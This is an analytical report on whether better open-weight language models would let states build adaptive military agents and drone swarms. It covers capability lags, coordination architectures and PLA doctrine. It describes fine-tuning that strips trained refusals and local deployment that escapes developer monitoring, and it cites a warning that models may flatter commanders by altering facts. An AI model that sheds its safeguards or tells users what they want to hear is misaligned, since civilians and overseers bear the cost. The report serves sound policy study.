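# How more capable open AI models could help states build adaptive agents and coordinated weapons

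## Open models, military agents and the argument in outline

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone, including armed forces, can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have all released such models. Some analysts expect that as these models improve, states will use them to build military systems they cannot build now, namely software agents that change their plans when the enemy does and groups of weapons that divide a task among themselves. Others doubt that such models are fit for military use, or that keeping the weights private would stop a determined state.

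### What publishing the weights permits

Weights are the numbers inside a model, set by training, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The file can fit on one ordinary hard drive. The trade news site Forkast put the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 1.4 terabytes.

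The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface, so it can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. This is an obstacle for military drone developers. According to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the AI governance institute GovAI, safeguards hinder the writing of code for military autonomy, customers cannot fine-tune the models on military data, and the companies may refuse to let their models run in a combat zone, where an enemy could steal the weights.

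Publishing a model removes all these obstacles at once. A defence ministry can run the model on its own computers, disconnected from the internet, so the developer can't monitor its use. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data to specialise it or change its behaviour. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, presented this as an advantage for the US military because contractors could retune a model with government data as the operating environment changed, and build it into low-power devices. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. CFG points out that users sometimes do this by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

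Developers also cannot recall an open model after release, because copies circulate indefinitely. For that reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises what developers do before release. Afterwards, they have only the licence to restrict use. Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models prohibited military applications, but *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls enforcement a challenge. It is hard to see how a company would police a foreign army's private copy.

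Closed models can also leak, in a weaker sense, through distillation. This means training a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it requires only those outputs. Forkast reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot covertly distilled Fable, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, on a large scale. If the allegation is right, some of Fable's abilities are already in a model that anyone can download.

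### Agents, autonomous weapons and swarms

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the results of earlier steps. In the tests in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), for example, a model received a written brief, wrote flight software for a simulated drone, ran a trial, read the logs, edited its code and tried again until it had used up its allotted flights. This kind of agent does an engineer's work before a mission begins. An agent could also direct weapons during a mission, but this is much harder because it must work at the speed of the fighting and often without a link to a data centre. An adaptive agent system, in either role, is one or more agents that change their plans or behaviour when conditions or opponents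 change.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) records a nearly identical definition from the US Defense Department. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, similarly covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining such weapons. According to an unofficial UN transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that is given only a class of targets and chooses among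 the objects it finds still counts. The agreement has little legal force. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states failed in November to authorise treaty negotiations and gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding.

These definitions do not require a language model, any other form of machine learning, or more than one weapon. A coordinated weapon system consists of several weapons that share information and divide tasks among themselves. A swarm is a coordinated system with many units and little central control, so fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarming in Ukraine in 2025, and no drones that could communicate, decide and adapt together.

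Most of the AI on military drones today is narrow: software that does one job, such as recognising a vehicle in a camera image or holding a course after the enemy has jammed the pilot's signal. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that the models run quickly on cheap chips. Underlying flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) notes that one such program, Betaflight, is open source and widely used by Ukrainian makers of attack drones. Betaflight is not a language model, and its popularity is not evidence about open-weight models, though people who talk about "open-source AI" at the front often confuse the two. The situation in the US armed forces is similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found mostly narrow applications that help people process data, and drones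 that still need significant pilot involvement.

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a 2026 newsletter post from Carnegie AI Safety, describes a possible future in which a language model serves as a drone's "brain", directing the narrow modules for vision, flight and navigation. One person would command many drones in ordinary language.

### The argument in five premises

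The claim that better open models would let states build more dangerous agents and weapons depends on five premises.

1. Open-weight models keep improving.
2. States can adapt them without permission.
3. Better models supply abilities that adaptive agents and coordinated weapons now lack.
4. States have, or can get, the hardware, data and organisation for the rest.
5. States could not have got the same abilities as soon by other means.

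Researchers track the improvement of open models by repeatedly giving open and closed models the same tests and measuring how long the open ones take to catch up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. For military purposes, how capable open models are may matter more than how far they lag, because an army does not need the best model if last year's is good enough for the task.

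The evidence that states adapt open models without permission comes mostly from papers, patents and tenders. Researchers linked to China's army built a military model, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, and Russia builds applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek instead of training large models from scratch, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Such documents are good evidence of what states intend to build but poor evidence of how well the systems work.

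The main technical question is whether better models supply the missing abilities. The evidence includes analysis of what the tasks require, controlled tests, and forecasts of when capable models will fit on a drone. GovAI judges that general-purpose systems still fall short of human drone operators in capability and speed. Anthropic found that its strongest models could write drone software that worked in simulation, with Kimi K3 some way behind. Anthropic sells closed models, so its warnings about open ones deserve some caution, but it published the limits of its tests, including the lack of any trial on real hardware. Choussat (2026) argues in the newsletter AI Frontiers that indiscriminate attacks on civilians need far less autonomy than selective attacks on hardened military targets. A state willing to kill indiscriminately may therefore gain little from a more capable model. The premise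 that better models supply missing abilities is more plausible for states that want precision or face an enemy who adapts.

Fielded systems, procurement records and supply records show what states have besides models. Data is accumulating. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train drone AI on that footage. Chips also cross borders. GovAI notes that China and Russia both use Nvidia's Jetson, the most widely fielded chip for running AI on a device. But Carnegie AI Safety argues that a drone's language model would be only as good as the intelligence it receives, and that the satellites, aircraft and data systems of the United States and China give them an advantage smaller states cannot match. The organisational capacity to adopt AI may be even scarcer. The Carnegie Endowment describes wide-ranging barriers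 to the spread of AI even within the US military, the world's best funded.

Testing the last premise requires a comparison with a world in which nobody published the weights, which no one can observe. Analysts must instead estimate what a state could do with narrow software, closed services, distillation, theft or a model of its own. The risk that release adds beyond these alternatives is its marginal risk, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes as unclear. Anthropic itself quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. If states have such alternatives, the weapons could be just as dangerous, but restricting open weights might do little to prevent them. If instead the technical premise fails, open models will help armies with reports, translation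 and planning but leave the weapons largely unchanged.

### The dangers at issue

The wider spread of advanced weapons is the danger most closely tied to open release. Precise weapons have depended on large numbers of engineers and analysts, which few countries have. Anthropic argues that models make this expertise less scarce, though materials and manufacturing remain a constraint for now.

Autonomous weapons could make conflicts escalate faster by leaving little time for human review. Carnegie AI Safety imagines drones that wait in enemy airspace and plan their own strikes, cutting the time between detection and attack from hours to minutes. If both sides have such weapons, one could retaliate for a mistaken strike before anyone has established what happened.

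Human control weakens partly because the enemy attacks it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that military planners worry about jamming of the link to remotely operated weapons. A weapon that can decide for itself keeps working when the link fails. But an adaptive system may drift from the mission its commander approved as it revises its plans. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". How much adaptation this allows will depend on how broadly a commander may set the parameters.

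Armies that field systems before they are reliable are likely to harm civilians by mistake. GovAI expects armies to field unreliable systems, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces. Choosing such places reduces the risk to civilians only to the extent that the army knows who is there.

A state can also use these tools against its own population without any weapon. Anthropic argues that the cost of the analysts needed to search the data is much of what protects people from being found, and that models lower that cost. Its test of linking social media accounts to individuals used simulated posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata.

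### A policy debate about other weapons

The policy debate on open weights has mostly concerned biological, chemical and cyber risks rather than military agents. CFG gives novel pathogens and automated cyberattacks as examples, and the concerns CSIS summarised in 2024 were software vulnerabilities and chemical and biological weapons. Testing has had a similar focus. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared the larger one with its best closed model on biological troubleshooting and found it 1.2 percentage points behind. The British and American AI institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities, as the title of the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) indicates. RSIS complains that forums on AI governance have paid little attention to military uses of open models.

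Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had already objected to this narrowing. They argued that fear of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had led policymakers to two instruments, limits on publishing weights and thresholds on the computing power used in training. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which almost no model then exceeded. Neither instrument covered armies' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Their main example is Gaza, where the Israeli military used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. These systems drew on personal data and, according to the paper, contributed to a heavy civilian death toll through faulty predictions.

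Developers train commercial models on information about private people, some scraped from the web and some bought from brokers. An adversary who can query such a model, or extract its training data, may learn things that help put those people on a target list. This worries Khlaaf and colleagues, who want developers to remove personal data from training sets and armed forces to consider keeping their systems separate from commercial models altogether.

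The tests of gpt-oss and Kimi K3 support the paper's claim that conventional military uses have been neglected. Its Gaza example supports less than it seems to because, as the paper acknowledges, the three systems were not foundation models (general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots). The example shows what error-prone targeting can do, but leaves open whether better language models would make it worse. The paper also claimed that foundation models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and so need military data for military work. That claim has held up poorly, since general-purpose models wrote working drone software in Anthropic's simulations.

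*Mind the Gap* claims that restricting publication is futile because attackers can recover training data and parameters through a closed model's ordinary interface. This is the paper's most awkward claim for the argument about open weights. It goes too far on parameters, since one of the studies the paper cites is titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and a state needs the whole model to run it on a drone. But the paper also describes distillation, in which attackers train their own model on another model's outputs and don't need its weights. The better distillation works, the weaker the premise that states could not have gained the same abilities as soon without open weights. The paper therefore makes a strong case for worrying about military AI, but also a case against treating open weights as its main source.

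## What adaptive agents and coordinated weapons require

A better model makes a weapon more dangerous only if it improves a task that the weapon must perform, or that people must perform to build or direct it. A language model can perform some of the functions that adaptive agents and coordinated weapons need, but others depend on sensors, radios, older algorithms and the orders that officers receive.

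### Three speeds of adaptation

A military system can adapt during a mission, when an agent replans in seconds or minutes; between missions, when engineers retrain its models on recorded data; or during development, when engineers or coding agents revise its software. Published weights help with all three, but for different reasons.

Software could revise plans during a mission before language models existed. In the 1990s, the US military used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to rework its transport plans, according to the Belfer Center report *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Such software handles the kinds of change that its programmers foresaw, while a language model can also respond to a change described to it in words. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory system that does this. When a robot fails, a controller sends the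 model a description of the failure and the rules that any new arrangement must obey. The model proposes how another robot could take over. If the proposal breaks a rule, the controller sends back the error and the model tries again. The average delay was 19.4 seconds, which is acceptable on a production line but too long for a drone approaching a tree. After reviewing many such systems, Li and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to occasional decisions, such as resolving a deadlock, than to continuous control of movement.

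An agent that uses a closed model can replan only while it is connected to the developer's servers. With the weights, an army can run the model on the vehicle or a nearby computer and keep replanning when jamming cuts the link or the developer withdraws its service. A drone's memory and computing speed limit the size of the model it can run. If the model is too large for the drone and runs at a headquarters instead, the developer can't cut off access, but the drone still depends on a radio link.

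Between missions, engineers can fine-tune a model on what its sensors recorded, if they have either the weights or a company willing to do the training. A common method called low-rank adaptation lowers the cost by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Suppose one layer of a model contains a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation might add two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. The engineers then train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as in the original table.

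Ji and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, trained small language models to respect limits on collision and reach. In simulated box-moving tasks, these models outperformed larger ones without that training. A state with good data may therefore gain more from a modest open model than from a stronger closed model it can't retrain.

A closed service offers a partial substitute called retrieval, in which software looks up relevant records and adds them to the model's input without changing the weights. Retrieval suits facts, such as a report that the enemy has begun to use a new decoy, but is less suited to teaching a model to recognise the decoy in a thermal image. It also sends the army's records to the company's servers.

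Owning a model's weights does not improve the data a state trains it on. FPRI (2025), a think tank in Philadelphia, warns that the Communist Party's filtering of intelligence could leave Chinese military models with sanitised or incomplete information. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), includes falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among its examples of how corruption might weaken the PLA. Neither source shows that such records have entered a training set, but a model trained on them would overestimate how well units perform.

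A model can write the software during development and then play no part in the mission. GenSwarm, another system in the survey, turns a plain-language instruction into control code, tests the code in simulation and installs it on the robots. Generating the code takes about six minutes, and the robots then run it without consulting a language model. Defense One (2025), a US defence news site, reports that the PLA wants language models to produce realistic simulations and training scenarios with much less time and labour. According to the Belfer Center, researchers at Xi'an Technological University have already used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations autonomously. The quality of these simulations matters because a coding agent improves its software only for the conditions in its tests, so testing in a simulation without jamming would not lead it to prepare the software for jamming.

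Engineers at their desks usually have an internet connection, so a closed service would work for them technically. Open weights let them keep classified code secret and use a model without a company being able to block them. But open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and the gap is likely to show when engineers write difficult software. Some states can use both kinds. The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use, which allows smaller states to license closed models.

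### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at any step ends the task. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a twenty-step task, the chance falls to about 36%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99% would raise the chance of completing the ten-step task to about 90%, so a small improvement in a model can make a large difference to a long mission.

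However, the model may not control every step. If five of the ten steps depend on a sensor or a radio link and still succeed 95% of the time, and a better model raises the other five to 99%, the whole task succeeds about 74% of the time.

A second attempt can help even more than a better model. If an agent notices every failure and retries once, both attempts at a step fail only 0.25% of the time, and the agent completes all ten steps in about 97.5% of cases. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes them in 77%. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found that systems that check results and correct the plan consistently outperform those that plan once. The assumptions behind this calculation hold less well in combat, where a drone may get no second attempt and a single jammer can cause failures at several steps and in several units at once.

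### What a group has to do

Coordination requires shared awareness, a division of tasks, a way to avoid duplicated effort, and a way to carry on after losing units or links. Even simple systems can fail at these. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, recall an app they built in 2014 for directing several civilian drones from a map. Drones given the same destination would fly to the same coordinates and collide, because the app had no rule for dividing one order among them. The developers worked around this by shifting each drone's destination by a small random distance. The app also couldn't detect a crash, so it kept showing the crashed drone's last reported position and gave the operator a wrong picture of the group.

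A lost link is harder to handle than a confirmed crash. A unit that loses contact may have crashed, or it may be working normally behind a hill. The other units risk duplicating its work if they take over too soon and leaving the task undone if they wait too long. A more capable model in each unit doesn't solve this, since none of the others can tell whether the missing unit is still working. The group needs a rule, set in advance, for how long to wait and which unit takes over.

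Language models do not acquire such rules automatically. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models as agents on a simulated grid. The agents sometimes formed clusters that did not share information with the rest, or crowded into one place and blocked each other, though the models tested were from early 2025.

### Central, hierarchical and decentralised control

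Under central control, one coordinator receives all the reports and assigns all the tasks. Under hierarchical control, leaders direct small groups and answer to a coordinator. Under decentralised control, the units divide the tasks among themselves.

If every unit communicates directly with every other, *n* units need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each unit has *n* − 1 partners and each link serves two units. Twenty units need 190 links and 200 units need 19,900, about 105 times as many. One broadcast can reach many listeners, so the units do not need a separate radio for each link. But each of the 200 units still has to take account of reports from 199 others, sent over radio frequencies that the enemy may be jamming.

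Central control of 200 units needs only 200 links, one between each unit and a separate coordinator, but losing the coordinator stops the whole group. A hierarchy reduces that danger. If the units form 20 groups of ten, each including a leader, 180 links connect leaders to members and 20 connect leaders to the coordinator. The total is still 200, but the coordinator handles only 20 of them, and losing one leader cuts off nine other units.

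Decentralised groups can also avoid the full 19,900 links if each unit communicates only with its neighbours. With six neighbours each, 200 units need 600 links. A message then takes several relays to cross the group, so units at opposite ends may act on different information.

Language models add to the burden because each one has to read the messages it receives. Yongchao Chen and colleagues, whose experiments Li and colleagues review, compared several ways of coordinating robots in simulated tasks. In one box-moving task, robots succeeded 25% of the time when their models settled everything by discussion, and 82.5% of the time under a hybrid arrangement, in which a central model proposed a plan and the robots' own models checked it. The researchers attributed the lower rate to the accumulated conversation, which used up the limited amount of text the models could read at once. In warehouse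 tasks with six robots or fewer, purely central control did about as well as the hybrid, though it took more steps.

Those experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models can take in far more text. A later system, LLM-Flock, kept five small physical drones in formation without a central coordinator. It combined language models with a rule by which each drone adopts the plans of better-connected neighbours. Because LLM-Flock also used newer models, both open and closed, we can't tell how much the rule contributed to its success. The drones sent their queries to remote servers, so they still depended on a link that a jammer could cut. It is also uncertain whether such systems would work with many more robots. None of the twelve systems that Li and colleagues compared in detail clearly exceeded about ten physical robots.

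### Language models and older algorithms

In many of the successful systems, the language model turns an order into a structured list of tasks, including which must come first and what abilities each requires. A conventional algorithm then works out the best way to allocate the tasks. A system called LiP-LLM does this with linear programming, a long-established method for finding the best solution within fixed constraints. Krishnan and Ting propose a similar division for their app, in which a model would interpret the operator's words and a planner would give each drone its own position, but they report no results.

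The older algorithms for calculating routes and allocations are fast and often guaranteed to find the best available answer. When Weizhe Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to route robots around one another, it took 15 to 30 seconds per step. With eight robots, it succeeded 20% of the time in a map of rooms and never in a maze. The strongest current models are much better at mathematics, so these success rates are out of date. But even if a model can solve the routing problem, it makes more sense to have it write a small program beforehand than to run the model repeatedly in flight, because the program can solve the problem in a fraction of a second on a cheap chip.

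The weakness of this division of labour is that if the model misreads the order, the algorithm will solve the wrong problem. In an early test with GPT-3.5, a simulated robot that was supposed to take its place on a circle headed for the centre instead. More capable models should misread orders less often and be better at deciding what to do when events have made the original order pointless. Progress in language models is therefore most likely to matter for interpretation and replanning.

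A model that does this work before launch does not need to fit on a drone. A state could run a large open model at headquarters, or use a closed one if the company permits it. Small open models become important when the plan fails in flight and the drone has lost its link to headquarters.

### Five criteria for judging a swarm

*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports a September 2026 warning from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. The institute said that flying hundreds of drones together impresses people easily but does not prove combat effectiveness. It named five abilities that have to advance together and described China's progress in each.

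| Ability | What CETC says China has | What CETC says is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones that reorganise after losses, jamming or broken links | The same resilience in mixed swarms that span air, land and sea |
| Situational awareness | Drones that combine their observations to identify and locate targets | Dependable detection of small targets against a cluttered background |
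| Planning and decision-making | Formation changes, route planning and task allocation in large fixed-wing swarms | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
| Mission execution | A full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea units and between armed services |
| Learning and evolution | Improvement through accumulated experience and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Fully independent learning during operations |

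CETC has an interest in presenting Chinese swarms as advanced, so the gaps it admits are more credible than the successes it describes. It also complained that the industry duplicates projects and favours hype over results, and it called for common interfaces and realistic drills.

Conventional algorithms and narrow machine learning can provide most of the strengths in the table. A better reasoning model could most clearly help with the gap in tactics against an adaptive opponent. Detecting small targets depends more on sensors and suitable training data, and getting different services' machines to work together depends partly on agreed standards.

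### Whether China's commanders would delegate

A swarm that can replan is useful only if its commanders let it act on the new plan. It is disputed whether China's commanders would. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post finding that the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, has published at least four articles since late July favouring more freedom for frontline commanders. An October article said slow chains of approval had made armies miss chances to strike in recent wars. It suggested giving a unit more authority as soon as a threat appears and taking it back once the danger has passed, while keeping strategic and campaign decisions at the top. In November, two air force researchers pointed to Ukraine's Delta, a battlefield information system. They said Ukrainian troops can strike a target in their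 assigned area without asking again if they received the authority beforehand.

American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide in this way. PLA commanders run their units jointly with political commissars, DroneXL notes, and party committees supervise the most important decisions. Jones and colleagues argue that this dual command could limit initiative and slow the PLA's response in wartime, and that the PLA could struggle to engage targets it had not planned for. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA directly. However, their study set out to examine weaknesses, and they had to infer wartime behaviour from peacetime encounters because China has not fought a major war since 1979. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, adds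 that the PLA's culture discourages departures from high-level policy, which probably makes it harder for the PLA to adapt to changes seen in foreign wars.

Others think the PLA could change. Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* contrasts that structure with mission command, in which superiors set the objective and leave the method to subordinates. Joel Wuthnow, whose argument INSS's *Research and Commentary* summarises, instead expects Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers to cause short-term disruption and then possibly produce a more centralised and more powerful force.

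A more centralised PLA could still use autonomous weapons, because delegating to a machine differs from delegating to an officer. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the purges and the military's enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders' competence. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have gone. If Lim is right, party leaders might be more willing to accept software that acts within limits they set than officers who act independently. The doubts about delegation would then count heavily against Chinese swarms that local commanders control freely, but much less against swarms that follow rules from the centre.

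Official doctrine still reserves the final decision for a human commander. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that explicit statements of this principle rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim counted by keyword and presents the results as evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to in print, which may differ from what officers privately believe.

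AI could also make central command worse. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a PLA Daily warning that models may alter facts to match their users' biases. A leader who has removed the officers most able to contradict him would be especially vulnerable to this.

### What open weights supply

Several requirements depend only partly on reasoning. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a Georgetown University study of thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, found demand for tools that enhance sensors and fuse data, as well as for decision support. Open models that process images can recognise unfamiliar objects without retraining. Li and colleagues caution that what these models learn from internet pictures may not carry over to thermal cameras or aerial views.

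Communications remain vulnerable regardless of who owns the model. *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, points out that broken links and damaged infrastructure create conditions that the designers of logistics models did not plan for. It adds that Chinese military publications repeatedly warn against relying too heavily on data networks. Only one of the twelve robot systems that Li and colleagues compared was explicitly designed for intermittent communication.

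Testing is easier to speed up in simulation than outdoors. That system's builders, Cladera and colleagues, tested it outdoors with one aircraft and one ground vehicle. Blowing leaves disrupted a laser sensor, a problem that had not appeared in simulation.

Manufacturing capacity also varies widely between states. RUSI, a defence institute in London, reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States installed 32,200. It argues that military machines draw on similar manufacturing capabilities. A state without such an industry can download the same model as China but still has to buy or build the drones.

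The table below takes as its starting point a state that already has narrow military software and some access to closed services.

| Requirement | Effect of open weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Supply | The state gets a model that interprets orders, replans and writes code, up to the level of the best open release and the limits of its own hardware. |
| Perception | Ease | Open image models provide a starting point, but the state needs suitable sensors and may have to retrain for them. |
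| Data | Ease | Fine-tuning an existing model takes less data than training a new one, but the state must still collect accurate recordings of its enemy and surroundings. |
| Communications | Leave mostly untouched | A local model needs no link to a company's server, but units still need links to share information and divide tasks. |
| Airframes | Leave untouched | Aircraft, motors, batteries and factories do not come with the weights. |
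| Testing | Ease | Models can write simulations and revise software between trials, but only field trials expose many faults. |
| Doctrine | Leave untouched | Political leaders and commanders decide what a system may do without asking. |

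## How far open models trail the best closed ones

A state that downloads a model gets reasoning only as good as the best open release, so the lag between open and closed models determines how long it waits for abilities that closed models already have. Recent estimates of this lag range from two to eight months. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the testers measured, and the longer estimates tend to come from the tests most relevant to adaptive agents.

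### Counting the months

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well on the same tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured this lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same level.

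By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Measured the same way, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, so it has not narrowed steadily.

The measured lag also depends on the dates used. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, so counting from the launch gives a shorter lag. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind closed models on sale is therefore a minimum estimate of the lag behind all closed models, including private ones.

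The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) usually compares American models with Chinese ones. This is close to comparing closed models with open ones, because the best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are mostly open. But some American models are open too. When CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss beat it on one of two hacking tests, by 49.5% to 40.0%, and lost on the other.

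### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was both two and eight months behind

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The theory treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

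p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty together from the results of 35 models. On its scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would, by this formula, solve it about 22% of the time.

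Among closed models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was closest in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

CAISI's figure is the better guide to general ability. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, whereas a company can choose which results to publish. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were also not public. Answers to public tests can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%, but both scored 96% on one public set of school mathematics problems.

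That tie shows a weakness in using any single figure for the lag. CAISI's formula assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything, and CAISI weighted the five fields equally. An evaluator who used only the mathematics tests would have found almost no lag, partly because the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so the tests can no longer separate them. Some tests are also poorly made. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had just reviewed eight benchmarks, of which it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to grade the other four.

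### GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, then four months old.

CAISI also compared it with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access that was among the strongest closed models of spring 2026. The table gives the percentage scores.

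| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Developing exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

A November report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese open models. CAISI's scores support that description for answering science questions, but not for writing exploits or long programs, where a model has to try something, see what went wrong and try again. An adaptive agent needs this ability to work by trial and error more than it needs to answer science questions.

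A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 software flaws that developers have since fixed. Given two hours per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 using the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview, which followed about two months later, did so on 157. CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind in hacking, but the model it had caught up with came just before this tenfold jump.

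Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the trials of both models. Four research institutions developed ExploitGym, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CAISI's separate testing is the better check on the result, and it also put Mythos Preview well ahead of GLM-5.2.

### Long exercises as a test of adaptive agency

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability with short tasks and long exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to eight that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

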